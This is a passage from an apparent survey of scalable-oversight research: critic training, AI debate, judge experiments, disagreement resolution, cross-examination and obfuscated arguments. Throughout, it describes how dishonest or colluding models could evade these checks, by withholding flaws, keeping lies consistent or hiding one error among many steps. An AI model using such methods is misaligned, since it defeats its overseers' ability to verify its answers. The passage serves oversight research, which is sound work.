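When the critic knows that the answer is correct, p is 0, and it gains by objecting only if b is greater than k / (1 + k). With k = 3, it would have to fool the judge more than 75% of the time. But the penalty also discourages the critic from reporting flaws it does suspect. If the judge is never fooled, the critic objects only when it is more than 75% sure of a flaw, so it doesn't report one that is 60% likely to be real. With a lower penalty, the critic would report more real errors but also raise more false alarms, the same trade-off as in the earlier critics.

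Training could instead reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, which would encourage it to defend correct answers. But this requires known answers, and even with them, DeepMind's critic learned slowly under such a reward.

Designers can remove some of the difficulty before any reward applies. Cheng and colleagues let their checkers report that the reasoning was insufficient but not refuted, so doubt alone did not count as proof of an error. Giving the critic private space to reason can also help. The critics in Arcadia's experiment had none, and they often announced and withdrew several flaws before finding a real one. By then, the researchers report, the judge was less likely to believe the critic.

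All these rewards assume that the critic is trying to earn them. Kenton and colleagues warn that two already misaligned models could easily collude, with the critic not reporting flaws it has found. They therefore propose starting this training before the models are inclined to collude. If the models collude anyway, the overseer sees the same "no flaws found" report that an honest critic would give for a correct answer.

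## Debate between models on opposite sides

A critic can win by objecting to everything, because it never has to defend an answer of its own. In a debate, each model has an answer to defend, and the judge chooses between the two. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train models whose answers people cannot check for themselves. The rules are short:

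1. Both models receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may state the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model said the most true and useful things.
5. Each model's reward is its chance of winning, so one model's gain is the other's loss.

The last rule makes the game zero-sum, so the models cannot both gain by misleading the judge. Irving and colleagues also considered rewarding both models when both act honestly, but concluded that this would make matters worse, because nobody can define honesty in advance and the models could agree on lies that sound consistent.

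The proposal rests on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a model that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, and two models trained against each other should both learn to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues present the premise as something to test for each kind of question and judge. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the answer from step 2, but then the protection depends entirely on what the model learned.

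### How a short debate can settle a large question

In one of the paper's examples, a person asks where to go on holiday. One model recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first model points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each model picks a point that the other seems unable to answer, so the judge hears one line of argument rather than every consideration for and against each place. If both models are strong debaters, the winner of that line would probably have won the others too.

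Counting prime numbers gives an exact example of the same idea. Suppose a model states how many primes there are up to 1,048,576 (2 to the power 20). It must also give the count for the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. The opponent names the half whose count is wrong, and the first model splits that half in two. After 20 splits they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to do 20 subtractions and test whether that number is prime, instead of testing about a million numbers. If the original total was wrong, at least one half must be wrong at every split, so an opponent that can count primes correctly can always name a wrong half. If the total was right and the first model stays truthful, the opponent has no wrong count to name.

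Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both models play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick computations can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who can only check an answer from a single model is limited to NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

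The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. It also allows the honest model to do an enormous amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest model needs only a manageable number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. (A later section takes up arguments whose errors the honest side cannot find.)

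### One persuader against another

In the prime-number debate, eloquence makes no difference, because the judge only calculates. Most questions end in a judgement instead, and then the judge is still deciding which argument is more convincing. Write H = 1 if the judge accepts an answer to question q, and H = 0 if not. With a single model, a wrong answer gets through if

there is an argument x such that H(q, x) = 1.

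With an opponent, it gets through only if

there is an argument x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

The second condition is stricter, which is the benefit of having an opponent. But H is the same fallible judge in both, and a reply succeeds by convincing H, so a misleading reply can defeat a true claim.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* measures this contest with Elo ratings, which chess players use to turn results into a measure of strength. Each model has a rating C for arguing the correct answer and a rating I for arguing the incorrect one. When two copies of the same model debate,

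judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((I − C) / 400)).

General skill at persuasion raises both models' ratings equally, which leaves only the advantage of arguing for the correct answer. A 200-point advantage gives an accuracy of 76%. If the model arguing for the wrong answer learned a trick worth 200 points that its opponent could not counter, accuracy would fall to 50%.

In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and no opponent argues against it. The experimenters made models more persuasive by generating several arguments and having another model select the one most likely to win. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. Extra skill therefore helped the correct side more than the incorrect one in those debates. This may not hold for other questions, or for tricks that work better for falsehoods.

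The debaters need to be about equally strong. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger model could lie in ways its opponent cannot refute, and they suggest using the same model on both sides. They are also uneasy about training a model to be as convincing as possible, and about judges who already believe something false. If an argument needs a premise that both models accept but the judge doesn't, a short debate may end before either model defends it.

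### Early experiments and the hidden text

In 2018, language models could not yet hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture and argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only those pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from the debate. In that debate, the dishonest program had to name its false digit at the start. Without this rule, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4%.

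The researchers had no model that outperformed people, so the experiment used a model that knew more than the judge in place of one that thought better. Most early language experiments did the same, using questions about stories several thousand words long.

The first results were negative. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people who knew a text wrote one argument for the correct answer to a question and one for an incorrect answer. Reading both arguments did not help judges who had not read the whole text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well with the arguments as without them.

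Michael and colleagues then got a positive result with longer debates. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from a university debating team, to debate and judge. As in their consultancies, debaters could quote short passages, and judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* used the same kind of question, but the debaters were language models and every debate lasted three rounds.

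| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Each of these debates had one right answer and the judge had to pick an answer, so the false acceptance rate is 100% minus the accuracy. Judges of human debates chose the wrong answer 16% of the time. With GPT-4, debate had no advantage over consultancy because the model was poor both as a debater and as a consultant. It kept repeating quotations, and its dishonest arguments were so unconvincing that judges were right more often when the consultant was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%).

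In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed useful evidence. In a third of them, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could object. The first problem may shrink as models improve, although better models will also be better at lying. An overseer can prevent the second problem by requiring another round.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists three reasons that Michael and colleagues gave for the difference from Parrish's results. Their debates were longer, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not see the story at all, whereas Parrish's judges had a short time to read it. The last difference turned out to be important. A judge who has not seen the story is close to guessing, so nearly any relevant quotation gives them new information.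 If one debater misrepresents the story, the other can quote the passage that shows it. Debate then works partly as a search, with two well-informed models picking out the few sentences that matter. In the human debates, judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story.

When the judge can already see everything, the debaters can contribute only reasoning, which the judge has to check. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, some of which relied on a source article hidden from the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and models of equal or lower ability judged. Debate beat consultancy on every set. But it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the article was hidden, and even then a judge who could read the article did better. On mathematics, logic and science questions without a hidden source,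 debate had a small advantage or none over the judge alone.

The same researchers also let models choose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use. In open consultancy, where the model argued unopposed, judges were about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, judges believed correct choices slightly less often and incorrect ones much less often. An opponent can therefore make judges less likely to accept wrong answers, even where debate does not make them more accurate than they would be alone.

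### Judges who start with a belief

The judges in the story experiments had no prior opinion. Before 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. Overseers, however, often already have a view. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports 448 debates and 448 consultancies judged by people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. Debate made both groups more accurate than consultancy did. But sceptics changed their minds in a similar pattern under both procedures, whereas the pattern differed for people with mainstream beliefs.

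Carro and colleagues studied the question in 2026 with current models and hid nothing from the judges. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Each pair was related to a broader belief. For instance, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market. About half the judges in each condition began with the correct broader belief and half with the false one.

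Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Both wrote at the same time, so neither had the last word. Judges chose a statement and gave their confidence before and after reading. The 507 human judgements came from five experiments: consultancy, debate, debate followed by a question on a related point, debate followed by a discussion with other people, and debate followed by a discussion with two language models.

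| Condition | Right before | Right after the debate or consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, but the group's low starting point exaggerates it. If everyone in that group had guessed at random the second time, accuracy would have risen to about 50%. The percentages imply about 92 people in this condition and 80 in consultancy. With groups of that size, the difference between 57.6% and consultancy's 48.75% could be due to chance.

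Results from the other conditions make it more likely that the effect is real. People who were about to join a discussion started near 50%, so guessing again cannot explain their rise to 63%, although the rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Across the main debate condition and the discussion groups, 61.3% of judgements were right after the debate, well above what chance would produce with that many people. Judges still approved the false statement almost four times in ten.

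An overseer could try to act only on confident verdicts. Only about a quarter of judgements were made with at least 85% confidence, and 25% of those were wrong, a high error rate for people who said they were nearly sure.

Carro and colleagues also calculated how accurate small groups would have been if they had voted. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. A vote weighted by each person's confidence went from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest accuracy of any procedure for human judges. These votes reuse the judgements from the debate and discussion experiments, where 61.3% of individuals were right, so weighted voting added about four points and simple voting about one. Actual discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after people talked it over. The UK AI Security Institute lists confidence weighting as an open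 question, and these results are weak evidence in its favour.

Results for model judges were mixed. The table shows judges that had received no instruction about what to believe.

| Model judge | Right before | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% (significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
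| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% (significant) |

The larger models probably knew most of the facts from training, so they had little to learn from the debate, and the debaters could still persuade them to abandon a right answer. This fits the earlier finding that debate helps most when the judge lacks information. The smallest judge in the table knew most of the answers before the debate but scored at chance after it, presumably because it could not evaluate the arguments.

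The researchers also instructed some judges to hold a false broader belief. Of these, Claude Sonnet 4 judges were right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro judges went from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told judges to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so these figures partly measure how each model handles conflicting instructions.

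In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, making the judges reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and those defending the right answer gave in more often than those defending the wrong one. Discussion improved accuracy only in seven-judge panels of different models with different assigned personas, where it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

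The debaters in these experiments didn't know what the judge believed and were not trained on the judge's verdicts. A model that had learned to exploit a judge's beliefs might mislead the judge more. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no experts verified them.

### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) tested whether rhetoric can win a debate regardless of the truth. The study used four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Judges who had not read the story were given two opening accounts of the facts, two arguments and two rebuttals, then chose a suspect.

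Each story had one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used one of four techniques:

- Anchoring arranges the points so that an early one sets the terms for the rest.
- Verbosity makes the speech longer and adds a further supporting reason.
- Fallacies include false dilemmas, straw men and hasty generalisations.
- Jargon replaces plain words with technical or legal-sounding ones.

The technique helped the accuser of the culprit in half of these versions and the accuser of the innocent suspect in the other half. That gives 4 × (1 + 16) = 68 debates, and each of the 369 participants judged one.

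Liu and colleagues calculated the influence of the techniques as

shift = ½ × (chance of choosing a side that uses the technique − chance of choosing it when its opponent does).

The shift was 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would win half of plain debates would win almost 59% if it used one of these techniques and about 41% if its opponent did. The techniques supported guilty and innocent accusations equally often, so the shift measures little besides their influence on approval.

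The 8.6-point figure is hard to apply elsewhere, partly because the researchers selected the debates for effectiveness. They showed each version to six model judges and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the side using the technique and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. The figure therefore describes rhetoric that had already worked on a model, and average jargon or padding may have less effect. But training a debater on a judge's verdicts also selects for effective rhetoric, with many more attempts, so this choice is reasonable for anyone worried about trained models.

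A more serious problem is that the researchers rewrote only the speeches of the side using the technique and kept the other side's speeches from the plain debate. If a rewritten speech added a false dilemma or jargon, the opponent's rebuttal still answered the original, better-reasoned speech, so nobody pointed out the fallacy or translated the jargon. Debate relies on an opponent to expose such things, and this experiment gave the opponent no chance to do so.

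Some evidence suggests that exposing the technique would have helped. The 30% of participants who correctly identified which side was using a technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the others. They may have been more careful readers, so the difference doesn't prove that a warning from the opponent would have had the same effect. The study also had no group that read the techniques without an opposing side, so it cannot show whether debate reduced their influence.

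No single technique had a significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, each based on a fraction of the participants, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The longer speeches also contained an extra reason, which a sensible judge might weigh, so verbosity was not purely rhetorical here. The results support a general susceptibility to this set of techniques, but they aren't enough for an overseer to decide which ones to ban.

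Participants chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two groups were about equal in size, overall accuracy was only slightly better than guessing. Liu and colleagues interpret the gap as an effect of speaking order. However, the order was fixed within each story, with the correct side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier. An overseer can avoid any effect of speaking order by having both models write at the same time, as Carro and colleagues did.

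### Letting the models resolve the disagreement

If part of the trouble is that debaters must keep defending their answers, another option is to let them change their minds. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this with pairs of different models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The procedure has five steps:

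1. Both models answer a question independently, and the procedure continues only if their answers differ.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the specific premise or step on which they disagree.
3. Each updates its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. A weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

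The test used 620 expert-level questions on which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. In the comparison debates, both models had to stick to their first answers. Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets, and 8 of those differences were statistically significant.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
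| Two independent arguments, no interaction | 57.0% |
| Resolving the disagreement | 62.1% |
| Copying the stronger model of each pair | 64.6% |

The 49.2% for debate is about what a judge would get by guessing between the two answers. Two independent arguments did better than a debate, so the adversarial exchange seems to have confused these judges. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but debate was ahead by about 3 points with the two stronger judges. That fits the idea that a judge has to be good enough to follow the objections.

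Under the new method, the models agreed on at least 96% of questions, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The approved answer therefore depended almost entirely on which model switched to the other's answer, and very little on the judge. When the models agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge approved it. GPT-4o switched to its partner's answer in 86% of its recorded decisions, more often towards the correct answer than away from it, while Claude switched in 46%.

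Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model, but disagreement resolution seems more vulnerable. In a debate, the opponent cannot concede and earns its reward by exposing a lie. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest model only has to hold its position until the other model gives in, which might not take long if that model switches as readily as GPT-4o. The judge would then read an agreed answer with no remaining objection to check.

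## Cross-examination and arguments too long to check

When two models agree on an answer, the judge has no objection to check, but can still ask questions. In cross-examination, someone questions a model about the parts and consequences of its claim, so that a false claim has to fit everything else the model says. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model commits to a precise claim, which it cannot reword later.
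2. The questioner asks about parts of the claim, or about things that must be true if the claim is.
3. The questioner compares the answers with the claim and with each other.
4. If any of them conflict, the questioner counts this as evidence against the claim.

Suppose a model claims that an octahedron, a solid with triangular faces, has eight corners, when it has six. The model repeats the claim when the judge asks about it directly. The judge then asks how many faces the solid has (eight) and how many of them meet at each corner (four). Eight separate triangles have 24 corners in total, and four of these meet at each corner of the solid, so the solid must have 24 / 4 = 6 corners, which contradicts the model's claim. The judge can find this contradiction without knowing what an octahedron looks like.

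A contradiction shows that at least one answer is false, but not which one. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) argue in *Higher-Order Evidence and Legal Cross-Examination* that the main goal of cross-examination is to undermine a witness's testimony through evidence about its reliability. An overseer who finds a contradiction should likewise stop relying on the model's answers. The contradiction is reason enough to withhold approval, but it does not prove that the opposite claim is true.

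### Questioning a single model

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), the best-known experiment on questioning one model, is now dated. It had an examiner model question another model about factual claims that model had made in answer to questions. The examiner wrote a first set of questions, read the replies, and could ask follow-up questions for at most five turns before judging the claim correct or incorrect. In one setup, GPT-3 played both roles under different instructions. The researchers ran each examination three times and rejected the claim if the examiner judged it incorrect in at least two.

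The table converts their GPT-3 results into error rates. For comparison, it includes a direct question, in which the model only had to say whether it was sure.

| Question set | GPT-3's answers that were right | False claims accepted after "Are you sure?" | False claims accepted after cross-examination | Correct claims rejected after cross-examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 80% | 82% | 22% | 5% |
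| TriviaQA | 74% | 80% | 28% | 5% |
| Natural Questions | 50% | 79% | 23% | 20% |
| PopQA | 44% | 77% | 29% | 20% |

Linked questions exposed far more errors than the direct question did. Acceptance after cross-examination was useful evidence that a claim was true, with a likelihood ratio between about 3 and 4, but the examiner still accepted more than a fifth of the false claims. The examiner may not have relied only on contradictions, since it could also compare the answers with its own knowledge. Cohen and colleagues counted a claim as rejected when the examiner reached no clear verdict, which happened in 9% to 15% of examinations.

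They also instructed models to make up false answers and then examined those. The examiners rejected 76% to 99% of them, depending on the model and question set. This is little evidence of how well examiners would catch a model that is trying to deceive, because these models were not told to defend their false answers. A deceptive model would choose its later answers to be consistent with the false one.

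*Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a stricter comparison. Its system extracts the individual statements from a model's answer and explanation and turns them into yes-or-no questions. For each question, it works out in advance what the model should answer if it is consistent with its explanation. This leaves the model less room to explain a contradiction away, but the system tests only whether the model's answers are consistent, not whether they are true.

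### Why a consistent falsehood passes

Cohen and colleagues manually read examinations in which the examiner had accepted a false claim. About 80% of these contained further false answers from the model. They suggest that the model had learned false facts that agreed with each other. In one of their examples, a model says that an octahedron has eight corners and that three edges meet at each. Three faces would then also meet at each corner, so the judge's calculation becomes 24 / 3 = 8, and the false claim passes the test that exposed it before.

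Another question might still expose the error. Eight triangles have 24 sides, and two sides meet at each edge, so the solid has 12 edges. Under Euler's formula, corners minus edges plus faces must equal 2 for a solid of this kind, but 8 − 12 + 8 is 4. The judge has to know the formula to notice this, because once a model's answers agree with each other, only knowledge from outside the conversation can show that they are wrong.

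A sincere mistake can go undetected for the same reason. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers a detector that asks a model follow-up questions and checks whether the model is saying things it believes are false. If the model is wrong about an event because its training data ended too early, the detector would probably find nothing, because the model believes its answer and its other beliefs are equally out of date.

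### Who asks the questions

A judge who asks the questions often doesn't know which consequence of a claim is most likely to be false. Dishonest human consultants, for instance, often deceived judges who could question them freely. An opponent that understands the subject can choose better questions and show the judge only the answers that conflict. The judge then needs less expertise, but has to rely on the opponent to find the weak point.

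A model that remembers its earlier answers can adjust later ones to stay consistent, whoever asks the questions, but a separate copy that has not seen those answers cannot. With language models, such a copy is easy to create by removing the earlier messages before asking the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include such copies in their definition of cross-examination, which allows the debaters and the judge to question copies that do not communicate.

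Questioning separate copies of a debater makes improvised lies risky, because each copy would have to invent the same answer. But the copies share their training, so they may make the same mistake or independently think of the same lie. A model could also work out its whole story before anyone copies it. A prepared story at least gives the opponent something fixed to attack, which is why researchers added cross-examination to debate.

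### Ambiguity, and the case for cross-examination in debate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters in human debates about physics problems kept escaping by using words that could mean two things. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, although there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10, which counts 5 twice.

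The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent challenges the first subclaim, and 5 and 7 if the opponent challenges the second. Both subclaims are true if "between" includes both ends, but then the total counts 5 twice. If the second range starts after 5, nothing is counted twice, but the second subclaim is false. A judge who sees only the subclaim under challenge may not notice that the debater is switching between these two meanings of "between".

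The remedy was to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which subclaim the opponent challenged, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. If the copy says yes, the opponent attacks the addition, and if it says no, the opponent attacks the second subclaim. If the debater later contradicts the copy, the opponent shows the judge both answers. People can't be copied, so in the human debates a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

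In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from problems in PSPACE, which the original theorem covered, to problems in NEXP, whose answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. But both results assume that debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the error in a false argument, and this assumption failed in practice.

### How obfuscated arguments hide an error

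Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. This can happen because it is sometimes much easier to know that a conclusion is false than to find the error in an argument for it. They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a large number chosen to be hard to factor. An efficient test can show that it has smaller prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who denies this can pick a number X and claim that there are no such factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which.

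Their general recipe works for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that both sides think has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one is false: the first if A is false, and the second if A is true. Neither debater knows which. When the opponent challenges one, the dishonest debater splits it in the same way, using another uncertain statement.

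After ten rounds of splitting, the full argument would have 2 to the power 10, or 1,024, final claims. Exactly one is false, and as far as anyone knows, each is equally likely to be the false one. The dishonest debater never has to write them all out, because a debate follows only one branch. The opponent has to guess at each split, and reaches the false claim with probability

(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

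In the other 99.9% of debates, the judge examines a true claim, and the dishonest debater wins. If the judge could instead see all 1,024 claims and check 100 of them at random, the chance of finding the error would be just under 10%. To reach 95%, the judge would have to check 973 of them.

Cross-examination does not help, because the dishonest debater can commit to every claim and answer every question consistently. Asking the honest debater to name the error does not help either. The honest debater can say only that there must be an error somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about an honest argument of 1,024 steps. Checking some of the steps is unlikely to show the judge which argument is flawed, because almost every step in the flawed one is correct.

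The argument about RSA-2048 would probably not fool a judge for long, since the judge can learn that factoring is hard and that failing to find an error therefore means little. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about natural-language arguments, because they constructed obfuscated ones for all the physics questions they were studying. Honest arguments looked similar. Two that were less than half written out already had around 30 steps each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step for the honest side to win. The researchers built this small set of questions and arguments themselves and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, but their work does show that the problem also occurs outside cryptography.

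They concluded that an overseer can trust a long argument only if random checks would expose a false one. The argument must either be short enough for someone to find a single error or be robust, meaning that its conclusion can be false only if many of its steps are. A few dozen random checks can be enough for a robust argument, as they can for a schedule with many violations.

### Writing out the whole argument

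Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids obfuscation by requiring the first model to write out every step so that a person could check it. The opponent reads all the steps and names one as wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Nobody has to guess which half of the argument contains the error. In the argument with 1,024 claims, the opponent can check each claim in turn, if each is simple enough to check by itself. The dishonest debater can no longer rely on uncertain statements such as A, because it has to support them with steps a person could check.

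In one of the paper's motivating examples, two models go through an entire legal contract, while the human rater sees only a few sentences, however long the contract is. In the simplest version of the theory, the number of human judgements does not depend on the length of the argument.

That version assumes a person who always gives the same answer to the same question. For people whose answers vary, the first model has to predict how often they would say yes. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, for example, it might exclude a study and predict that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, raters judge the study, and the first model wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

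Small errors in these predictions can add up, so the theorem also limits how sensitive the outcome may be to them. Suppose that changing the probability of every human answer by at most a small amount changes the probability of the final outcome by less than K times that amount. The number of human answers needed then grows in proportion to K², so an argument that is ten times as sensitive needs 100 times as many. A constant number of answers can also be large. By the paper's formula, one disputed step with K = 1 needs about 20 million. A proof doesn't have to use the smallest possible numbers, so this doesn't estimate how many answers a practical procedure would need, but it shows that the theorem is far from a usable procedure.

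The larger restriction is that a complete argument must exist, and the model must be able to write it. An expert may know something from long experience without being able to justify it in steps that a layperson can check. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether it can be extended to judges who are wrong about some questions.

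### Counting what the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little of a debate the judge needs to inspect. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate together, that the judge has to read to reach the right verdict. They model a computation as a circuit made of simple gates, each with two inputs. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the number of that gate, its claimed output and its two inputs, so

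bits read ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3.

For a circuit of about a million gates (2 to the power 20), this is 23 bits, 20 of which only specify which gate to check. The paper's main theorem is that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits needed grows only logarithmically with the question's length. No protocol can do fundamentally better for questions whose answer depends on every bit of the input.

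This result is encouraging because the judge needs little time, but it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. The debaters in this model are all-powerful, so the opponent always finds the faulty gate. If one claim among 1,024 is false, the judge needs to read only about 13 bits when the opponent can find it, but will approve a false conclusion after that short reading when the opponent cannot.

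### Rejecting arguments that depend on every step

Another approach keeps the short, branching debate but changes who has to find the error. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) present in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the two models have different tasks:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its answer into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
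3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that subclaim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

If neither model can find a flaw, the estimator wins. In the earlier example, the prover splits the false claim F into A and "if A, then F", and the estimator gives each a probability of 50%. To win, the prover has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong, but it chose A because nobody knew whether A was true, so its obfuscation now hurts its own case.

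Some correct arguments also lose. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 1,024 correct steps, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9%. Those probabilities would also fit an argument that always has one wrong step somewhere, and such an argument would prove nothing. The prover would have to show that a step deserves 100% instead of 99.9%, a difference that may be too small to demonstrate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover to find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. They argue that overseers should distrust unstable arguments anyway when each step rests on an imprecise human judgement.

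If the prover can find a stable argument whose subclaims it can solve, it can win against any estimator. If the prover's answer is wrong, an honest estimator can win on average, even when the argument is unstable, using not much more computation than the prover. This second guarantee protects against false acceptance. But the average is over many questions, so the estimator may still lose on a particular one, and its winning strategy depends on how the prover plays. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which was disclosed in July 2026 and corrected by changing the definition of stability.

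Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replace the estimated probabilities with a simpler rule. The first model splits its claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. The second model can either win immediately by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, or choose one subclaim at random to examine further. The second model doesn't need to know which subclaim is false.

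In their example, a claim counts as justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose the first model labels 66 of 99 papers as meeting both conditions. If the claim is not justified, at most 49 papers meet them, so at least 17 of the 66 labels are wrong. Checking one of the 66 at random finds an error with a probability of at least 17/66, just over a quarter. If the model instead labels 50 papers this way, a single wrong label could change the result, and a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The second model may reject such an argument as too sensitive.

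Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 when two thirds of the papers supposedly qualify and 50 when 50 of the 99 do. If every split has a sensitivity of at most ρ and the argument has d levels, then

probability of catching a false answer in one debate ≥ 1/ρ^d.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is at least 1/64. Repeating the debate 191 times would catch a false answer at least 95% of the time, with at most one human judgement per debate. Checking every final claim would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgements.

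The savings disappear for the argument with 1,024 claims. Each of its splits has two parts and a sensitivity of 2, so over ten levels the chance of catching the error in one debate falls to 1/1,024. A 95% chance of catching it would take 3,067 debates, about three times as many human judgements as checking every claim once. An overseer therefore has to limit both the depth of an argument and the sensitivity of each split.

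This protocol gives stronger guarantees than the prover-estimator version because they hold for each question separately, and honest play is each model's best strategy whatever the other does. The paper also proves that no protocol of this kind can use substantially fewer than ρ^d human judgements if models can only query human judgement and not analyse how it works. Debate about fragile arguments will therefore continue to require many human judgements unless researchers find another kind of assumption to rely on.

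### When the human answers are wrong

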